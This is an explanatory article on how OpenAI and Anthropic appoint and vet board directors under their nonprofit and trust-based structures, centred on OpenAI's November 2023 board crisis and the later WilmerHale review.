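# How AI companies with nonprofit or hybrid governance choose and vet their board directors

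## What does choosing a director involve at these companies?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are leading developers of artificial intelligence. Both raise money from investors and sell products, but they differ from most companies in who chooses their directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group. At Anthropic, a panel of trustees without a financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), elects a majority of the authorised directors. The founders of both companies gave similar reasons for these hybrid arrangements. They said that AI might become immensely powerful and that not every decision about how to build it should depend on investors' returns.

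A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a corporation. Both companies are Delaware corporations, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Directors rarely run daily operations, but they choose and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest decisions, such as a merger. Unless a company's own rules differ, each director has one vote, more than half of the seats make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, three directors at a meeting of four can therefore bind the company, and one appointment can change who controls it.

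### Whom directors serve

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests above their own. Nonprofit directors pursue a different purpose from business directors, but Delaware courts judge them by the standards developed for businesses, according to a LegalTech News article that cites the 1991 case *Oberly v. Kirby*.

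Directors of an ordinary company ultimately work for the shareholders' financial benefit. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors pursue the charitable purpose in its founding certificate. Under the certificate OpenAI filed with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the organisation exists to fund AI research that benefits the public, and none of its income or assets may go to private persons.

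OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

No court had ruled on that duty until 29 July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, decided a dispute over a rescue financing. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a private PBC that needed capital turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two nominees on its board. A committee of independent directors negotiated terms that would raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85% once their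 debt converted into shares. Other shareholders sued. Under a 1986 precedent called *Revlon*, directors selling control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors cannot have that as their sole aim. It dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

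That standard is easy to meet, so it protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission as well as those who put money first. The public cannot sue under these provisions, and shareholders can sue only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, add that the statute gives no particular weight to the public benefit, and they ask how anyone would quantify progress towards "benefiting humanity". With so little oversight from the courts, a PBC's conduct depends mostly on who sits on its board.

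OpenAI Group has a stricter rule for safety and security decisions. According to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the board must consider only the mission in these decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *November update* criticizes the provision for not explicitly covering other decisions, such as those about lobbying.

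PBC status alone does not give outsiders a say in who sits on the board, and a company can drop it. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, with no nonprofit or trust above it. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its social and environmental record every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI ended its benefit corporation status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report. A company can also keep the status and reword the public benefit it commits to. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's stated aim changed from AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in its 2021 certificate to "the long term benefit of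 humanity" in later ones.

### From an empty seat to removal

A seat opens when a director leaves or the board grows, so whoever sets the size of the board can create or eliminate a vacancy. The default rules are in the part of the Delaware Code that opens with *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*. The remaining directors may fill a vacancy, even if only one is left. If the seat belongs to a class of shares, only directors whom that class elected may fill it.

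Filling a vacancy requires the appointment right, the legal power to put a person on the board, which usually comes with the power to remove that person. A Delaware company can attach this right to a special class of shares, however little those shares are worth. Anthropic's Class T stock carries the power to elect directors and a very small financial claim, as the outside lawyers who designed the arrangement explain (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights over OpenAI Group and can replace its directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At an ordinary startup, investors negotiate for board seats when they put in their money, which Fan and Nguyen describe as a way to reduce the risk of the investment.

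Delaware law prescribes no method for finding directors, so people with no formal say in the choice, such as a chief executive, a large investor or staff, can still push for a candidate. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, nearly all of its employees signed a letter naming Bret Taylor as a director they wanted, and Taylor became chair. Startups and nonprofits also look for directors in different places. According to LegalTech News, a startup board usually has founders, representatives of the largest investors and eventually one or two independent directors. Nonprofits favour subject experts, people who can bring in donations, and members of the community they serve.

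The law also leaves companies to decide how to vet candidates, which means checking their competence, financial ties, other posts and past conduct. Delaware requires only that a director be a human being, though a company may add its own qualifications. State law deals with conflicts of interest mainly one transaction at a time. A deal in which a director has a stake is safe from challenge if, for example, the board knows the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. The people appointing a director decide whether to examine such stakes beforehand.

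The vote can be a formality. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote, and whoever draws up the list of nominees makes the real choice. If two people claim the same seat, a director or shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to decide between them.

Most directors serve one-year terms. A company may instead divide its board into up to three groups whose terms end in successive years. With three equal groups, a hostile majority of shareholders needs two annual elections to take control. Directors stay in office until someone succeeds them, so a late election favours the incumbents. If 13 months pass without an election, a shareholder or director can ask the court to order a meeting.

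Ordinary companies and nonprofits can differ most in how they remove directors. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, only the shareholders can remove a director, not the other directors. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces this rule through a 2010 judgment, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. A chief executive dismissed by the board can therefore remain a director. If holders of a special class of shares elected a director, only they can remove that director without cause, so other investors who object need to show cause.

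### Three ways of filling seats

When shareholders elect directors, the choice belongs to people who lose money if the company does badly, which provides a check on careless or self-serving managers. But investors who supply more capital get more votes, which is a problem for a company with a mission. Fan and Nguyen cite the startup NetScaler, where the venture capital firm Sequoia came to own 60% and the founder ended up with 3%. They note that when a company runs short of money and has to raise more on poor terms, the new investors may install a new board that they control.

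Sitting members of a self-perpetuating board elect their own successors, so nobody can buy a seat. Many US nonprofits work this way. This arrangement also keeps out anyone who might correct the board when it errs, apart from courts and state officials, and members may go on choosing people like themselves. Fan and Nguyen criticize OpenAI's board before November 2023 on these grounds. Several of its members over the years had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Fan and Nguyen argue that this narrowed the board's range of views. Their evidence is mostly affiliations, which show that these people moved in the same circles, but not how any of them voted or why. The lawyers in LegalTech News have a more concrete complaint, that no member of that board represented investors and none had deep experience of governing a company or even a nonprofit.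 They also warn against confusing legal control with actual power. A board that answers only to itself may have full legal authority but few allies when it uses that authority.

Having a separate nonprofit or trust appoint directors is meant to let investors keep their shares and returns while people with a different duty choose the board. This guards against a takeover by investors and against entrenchment, since the nonprofit or trust can replace the board. But someone must also choose the appointers, who can become self-perpetuating just as a board can. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

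The body that appoints a board can also have nearly the same members as that board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group were identical except for one person. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* identified this as a weakness. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid fragmented governance, but if the Foundation's directors ever wanted to replace the company's board, they would mostly be replacing themselves.

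The weak point at Anthropic is that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues present this override as a failsafe for investors. The required supermajority rises over time, but the trustees' authority still depends on enough shareholders accepting it.

### OpenAI's board from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began with a self-perpetuating board and later created a company under the board's control. Its founders incorporated it in December 2015 as a nonprofit without shares. Under the January 2016 bylaws, the sitting directors were also the corporation's only members. Only the members could elect directors, which they did annually, remove them, set the board's size at one to seven directors, and amend the bylaws. A majority of the members could remove a director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without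 a meeting or advance notice. Ordinary board decisions, by contrast, required either a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice or the written agreement of every director.

OpenAI's August 2017 registration form lists three directors: Musk, Sam Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also president. Two of them were also funders. Altman had lent the organisation $10 million, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, and Musk had put in $50 million by the time he left the board in February 2018.

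By March 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than they expected to raise as a charity. That month OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. Their stakes gave investors and employees no vote on directors. They also signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

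Two further rules dealt with conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. The second rule is a form of recusal, in which a director with a conflict of interest withdraws from a decision.

The lawyers in LegalTech News doubt that the law let directors put humanity's interests first and disregard those of investors and employees. The signed agreements weaken that doubt, because the people with money at stake had accepted in writing that humanity's interests came first.

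OpenAI's announcement lists eight directors, one more than the 2016 bylaws allowed, so the directors had evidently raised the limit themselves. Three were employees: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Altman, who was by then chief executive. The five outsiders included Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the company. (OpenAI's page names Shivon Zilis where TechCrunch listed Sue Yoon, so one name is uncertain.) Investors could sit on this board, but none had a right to a seat. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committed $13.75 billion, but it had no seat, which Fan and Nguyen call a departure from standard practice for a lead investor.

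Hoffman left in March 2023 because of potential conflicts with his other investments. By November the board had shrunk to six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI had promised a majority of independent directors, but by Fan and Nguyen's count only three of the six qualified. If the voting rules of 2016 still held, any four directors could remove the other two, and nobody outside the board had a vote.

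## How was OpenAI's board replaced in November 2023?

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman from the board. Five days later, Altman had his job back and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. The two sides spent much of those five days arguing over who should be on the board, a dispute that had begun months earlier.

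Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. During the case, lawyers put sworn testimony and private messages on the record, whereas reporters in 2023 had relied mostly on unnamed sources. But the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier, and at least one had money at stake. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, still had a financial interest in OpenAI in October 2025 and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

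### The empty seats

OpenAI had nine directors at the end of 2021. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists ten from the company's tax filing for that year, but these include both Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner, who replaced him in the autumn. Both had links to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked Toner. If so, a departing director could in practice choose their own replacement.

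By November 2023, three of the nine directors had left: Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas. Hoffman said he was leaving by choice because of a conflict of interest, which concerned Inflection, a competing AI company he had co-founded. But people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it, and that Hoffman privately played down his role at Inflection (*Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, 2023). Altman did not respond to Semafor, and Hoffman declined to comment.

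These departures made Altman's dismissal possible. Four votes are a majority on a board of six or seven, but not on a board of eight or nine. Hoffman's vote alone would not have saved Altman, although Semafor suggests that Hoffman's stature might have. Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the departures.

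Altman had been trying to add directors. He and some board members clashed over who should fill three open seats, according to a New York Times reconstruction reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Because sitting directors elected new ones, a board of three employees and three outsiders could easily deadlock.

In October 2023 Altman tried to remove Toner, one of the outsiders. Toner and her co-authors had published a paper praising Anthropic for delaying a product and criticising the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman objected that such criticism from a director could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating it. Toner's departure would have left three employees and two outsiders on the board. The employees could then have filled the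 empty seats without an outsider's vote if all three, including Sutskever, voted together. Sutskever testified that he had at one point expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to leave. He thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate".

The directors and Altman disagree about what he did next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) gives the directors' version, based on unnamed sources. In that version, Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another, telling some of them that Tasha McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". But Bloomberg's sources also said that Altman later offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. If they are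 right, he conceded at least part of the complaint. The directors declined the offer because they thought an apology for one incident would make it look like the whole reason for dismissing him.

### The dismissal and its stated ground

Sutskever and the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had meanwhile been discussing Altman's conduct among themselves. One of the outsiders, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent all three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman because, he testified, Altman "would just find a way" to make the discussions "disappear".

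Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. In 2025 he still stood by his concerns, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

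On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). If the 2016 bylaws still applied, they seem to have let the four remove Altman and Brockman from the board without warning, by written consent. As the only directors left, the four could then decide everything else by unanimous written agreement. A meeting of all six would have alerted Altman, and the four feared that he would use the time to rally his allies. Removing Brockman therefore helped procedurally, although Sutskever had also written a memo criticising him.

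The board announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no examples. Within two days, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance, finance, safety or security. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer, Emmett Shear, whom the directors made interim chief executive on 19 November, said that they had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

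Toner gave a fuller explanation at the trial, saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the alleged lies or omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its startup fund and the release of products such as ChatGPT, according to Field. McCauley testified that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

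Altman rejects that description. When Musk's lawyer asked him on the witness stand whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson cited the senior managers' unanimous request for his return as evidence that he was an effective leader who was open to other views. Their support does not establish whether he misled the board, since managers can value a chief executive who limits directors' involvement.

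### Five days of bargaining

On the afternoon of the announcement, the directors spoke to about 15 executives. They said Altman had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. The executives told the directors to resign that night or everyone present would leave. By the next morning, customers were considering other suppliers and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's staff. D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help steady the company.

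The directors were now considering Altman's return, but they wanted new colleagues who could control him. They proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who had chaired Twitter's board. Taylor was the first candidate everyone approved, and he agreed to help the two sides negotiate.

The directors also searched for another interim chief executive after Murati told them she could not continue in the role. Sutskever testified that they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said Toner was the most supportive and none of the other directors opposed the idea. Toner called this false in a post that the Marketing AI Institute quoted, denying that she made the call happen or that the other directors supported a merger. Both agree that the call took place. Sutskever said the talks ended very quickly because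 Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Fortune (2023) reported that on Sunday 19 November the directors had agreed in principle to step down but would not do so formally, and that they were vetting possible successors. Altman and his allies gave them until 10 a.m. to resign. His side proposed Penny Pritzker, commerce secretary under President Obama, and Diane Greene, who co-founded the software company VMware and ran Google's cloud business. The two sides could not agree on the candidates, on whether Altman should regain his board seat, or on whether a law firm should examine his leadership.

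Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took part in these exchanges although Microsoft had no seat on the board. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. That evening the directors broke off the talks and appointed Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. This surprised Altman, who said they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati told him that the directors had explained to her why they thought he could not be chief executive. They may have changed their minds, or they may have kept both options open throughout. The New York Times account supports the second possibility, because it says they looked for another interim chief in case the talks failed.

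Just before midnight Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a laboratory at Microsoft, and he invited OpenAI's other employees to join them. By morning more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff had signed a letter to the board, and the number later passed 750. The signatories said they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and they named Taylor as a director they would accept. They objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman, and to its decision to replace Murati two days later.

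Murati signed the letter first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter is good evidence that staff would not work under the old board, but the push for it did not come entirely from rank-and-file employees. Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had been pressing for the directors to resign since the weekend. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the letter to the board, she replied that it "wouldn't matter".

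On Tuesday 21 November D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. According to the New York Times account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Altman liked the idea, but he seems less enthusiastic in the messages released at the trial. GeekWire describes a text conversation from that day in which Altman discussed board candidates with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. That evening Altman set out a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith called Summers smart "but so mercurial", and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the state of the negotiations. He added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. He may have meant Summers or the whole arrangement.

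Earlier in the conversation, the executives had discussed more than a dozen other candidates. Scott gave Greene, whom Altman's side had proposed two days before, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran of the games industry, but dropped the idea when Nadella noted Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. The executives responded more favorably to Belinda Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Airbnb. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Scott offered to quit Microsoft for six months and take a seat himself, though he said he was not really serious.

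Musk's lawyers argued that the conversation showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the conversation. The outcome partly supports both sides. None of the people Microsoft's executives proposed joined the initial board, although Desmond-Hellmann joined later, and Summers got a seat despite Smith's doubts. But Altman asked Microsoft whether it could accept the arrangement, which suggests that its answer mattered, and neither of the candidates Nadella objected to got a seat.

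Nadella also asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers spoke that day with Nadella, D'Angelo, Altman and others. They asked about his views on AI and management, and he asked them about the turmoil and whether he could act as a broker. The deal was only hours away, so there was little time to examine anything else about him. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said that he had not thought safety was the problem and that he wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

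### What each side gave up

They reached a deal late that night. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman dropped his demand for a board seat and accepted an independent investigation of his leadership and dismissal. Brockman also returned to the company without regaining his board seat. Altman had wanted a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but the directors refused to give one.

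The three members of the new board were chosen for different reasons. Both sides already trusted Taylor enough to let him mediate, and the staff had asked for him. Summers had no part in the dispute, and his addition persuaded Altman to give way on his own board seat and the investigation. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. According to Bloomberg, the outgoing directors pushed to keep him partly because they wanted someone on the board who would remember what had led to the crisis. Altman's reasons for accepting him are less clear, but D'Angelo had been his main counterpart in the final talks and held only one of the three votes.

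Laird (2023), in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*, reported that by the end of the month OpenAI had made the new board official and given Microsoft a non-voting seat. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, collected criticisms from recruiters who specialise in boards. They objected that three directors were too few and that all three were white men. Patricia Lenkov of Agility Executive Search wanted people with legal, cybersecurity and governance experience, and Greg Lau of RSR Partners wanted more who understood AI. OpenAI had called the board "initial", so the three could still recruit others. As on any self-perpetuating board, the first directors would choose the rest, which is why both sides fought so hard over those seats.

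### Why a board with full legal power gave way

The directors never lost their legal authority. After they removed Altman and Brockman, four directors remained. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote. The three could have kept their seats and left Shear in charge.

The board would have had very little to govern if employees had left for Microsoft. When Shear called a staff meeting on his first night, about a dozen people came. Employees who resign from a startup usually give up their colleagues and the equipment they need, but Nadella's offer spared OpenAI's staff most of that loss, since Microsoft had the computing power to let the same people continue the same work. Many employees also had a financial stake in OpenAI's value. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, and Bloomberg reports that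 the directors who wanted Altman out had not foreseen how fast employees would rally behind him.

Microsoft had strong reasons to step in. It had committed billions of dollars, and Nadella testified that it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" for technology it might otherwise have developed itself, according to GeekWire. He learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. When he asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and spoke only in generalities. Once Nadella felt sure there had been no malfeasance, he backed Altman. Other prominent people in Silicon Valley also backed him, including the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who both urged Altman to fight for his job.

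The directors did not give a convincing explanation, which might have slowed all this. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to say little in public. Some of their information came from employees who feared what would happen if Altman learned they had complained, and details could have exposed those employees. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and telling them of an "evil coup".

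Murati was best placed to fill the gap, since her complaints had helped persuade the board and the staff knew and trusted her. By Toner's account, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the directors could "legitimize" their decision. Toner said Murati did not see that she could do this herself by telling her team what she had told the board. Toner testified that Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati described her concerns as "completely management related" and stood by them. This allows a less damning reading, that she wanted Altman to manage better but never thought her complaints justified dismissing him in this way.

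Kwon and Toner also disagreed about what the directors' duty required. At the meeting with executives on 17 November, Kwon told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Her answer is defensible for a nonprofit, since its directors serve its charitable purpose and the company is only a means to that end. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

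Microsoft's offer made Toner's position harder to act on. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have continued the research under Altman at an ordinary company, outside the nonprofit's control. By negotiating, the directors kept the research under a nonprofit board that still included one of them, with an investigation to follow.

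## What did the outside review of OpenAI's crisis examine?

The settlement of 21 November 2023 put Sam Altman back in charge of OpenAI and left it to an investigation to determine whether he had misled the directors who dismissed him. The two sides had argued over whether to hold an investigation, but Altman welcomed "the board's independent review of all recent events" in his statement on returning, which 9to5Mac reproduced. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review between December 2023 and March 2024. It examined why and how the old board had dismissed Altman, and the new directors relied on its findings when they confirmed him as chief executive.

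### How a board investigates a leadership dispute

Directors who have fallen out with a chief executive are witnesses to the dispute, so they are badly placed to judge it. The usual solution is a special committee of a few directors who took no part in the events. The committee hires a law firm, agrees with it on what to investigate and gives it access to the company's files. The lawyers read emails and interview people, but unlike a court, they cannot force anyone to testify, so they depend on former directors and former staff agreeing to talk. They report to the committee, which either decides the matter or makes a recommendation to the full board.

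The law firm works for the committee, even if it is independent of everyone it investigates. The committee sets the scope, hears the findings first and normally decides who else may hear them. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained that this arrangement is appealing because attorney-client privilege protects what the lawyers find, so the client can usually keep its communications with them out of court. He said boards generally use these investigations to find compliance failures and to head off complaints that they did nothing. He added that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

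Directors can learn what happened from such a review, but it is less convincing to outsiders, who see only what the client releases. Outsiders had an unusually strong reason to want detail about OpenAI. Its nonprofit board elected its own members, so no shareholders could demand an explanation and vote out directors who refused to give one.

### Who commissioned the review and set its scope

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers chaired the special committee, which hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Both had joined the board after the crisis, whereas the third director, Adam D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman.

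In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a journalist who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, said that the directors who had fired Altman demanded the review as a condition of leaving. Taylor and Summers later wrote that commissioning it was the first step they took after the former board asked them to serve. The two accounts are compatible, but by giving up their seats to get the review, the departing directors lost their vote on its scope and on what happened to its results.

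WilmerHale reviewed the events surrounding the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive, according to OpenAI's announcement of 8 March 2024. The firm examined complaints about management and governance that had reached the old board, and other issues it identified itself. It read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses. Toner and McCauley were among the people it interviewed. OpenAI said that the committee had given the firm the resources and authority for a comprehensive review and that "many" employees had cooperated, but did not say how many had declined.

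*An OA update*, a forum post from around the end of the review, describes the investigation less favorably. Its writer had heard that the investigators were not offering confidentiality and had limited the investigation to the firing. These claims are second-hand and unsourced, so they are weak evidence. If true, the lack of confidentiality would matter a great deal, because the old directors had withheld details in November partly to protect employees who feared Altman's reaction, and Altman was running the company again by the time WilmerHale began its interviews.

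### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI published a summary of the findings, not the evidence behind them. The main finding was that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the board had not acted because of worries about money, about how safe or secure the products were, about how fast OpenAI was developing them, or about what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff much the same within two days of the dismissal. He may have been right, but the public learned little about the cause of the crisis from the three-month investigation that employees had not already heard from him.

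WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. This means that the directors were truthful about their reasons and had not invented the complaint about candour to hide another motive. They could still have been mistaken in believing that Altman was misleading them.

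The directors expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor put this more generously in a call with reporters, saying the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith". The published summary does not include that phrase.

WilmerHale was more critical of the procedure. It found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. Ilya Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed, which supports this criticism. The directors had kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would rally his allies. OpenAI did not say in its summary whether WilmerHale considered that fear reasonable, or how the board could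 have heard Altman's side without giving him time to organise.

On the legal question, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Most disputes between a board and a chief executive would end with the same two findings, because a board needs very little legal justification to dismiss a chief executive and only extreme misconduct would require it to do so.

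David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, set a more demanding standard for chief executives when he testified for Musk in 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive if it decides that person is not advancing the mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the facts on which he gave opinions, so his testimony does not establish what Altman did. But it is compatible with WilmerHale's findings, because conduct can be unacceptable without requiring dismissal. The old board had to decide whether OpenAI's mission would be better served with or without Altman, and the published findings do not cover that.

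Taylor announced that the new directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". OpenAI attributed this endorsement to the directors and not to WilmerHale, though headlines and later arguments often merged it with the review. After hearing the findings, the special committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire the two men. D'Angelo, who had taken part in the events under review, sat on the board that approved the outcome.

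The old board had decided to rehire Altman under extreme pressure. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). That was a good reason to bring Altman back, but it had no bearing on whether the complaints against him were true. The review was the new board's chance to consider those complaints calmly, although by then Altman was back in office and had the staff's support.

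Altman regained his board seat the same day. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that Brockman would rejoin too, but OpenAI announced a seat only for Altman.

### What the review left out

WilmerHale's assignment concerned the people who had run OpenAI before and during the crisis. The announcement contains no assessment of whether Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were suitable directors, or of how the two sides had chosen them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. An investigation into the dismissal could not have settled that concern. OpenAI also reported no findings about Microsoft's part in the negotiations. Altman's messages with Microsoft executives about board candidates became public only through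 Musk's lawsuit.

The board's structure also received little attention. During the review, Bloomberg Law said a key question was whether WilmerHale would scrutinise OpenAI's corporate structure. The published findings do not mention that structure, although the directors' deadlock over empty seats had helped cause the crisis. After the review, the directors still chose their own successors. They elected three new directors on the day OpenAI announced the results.

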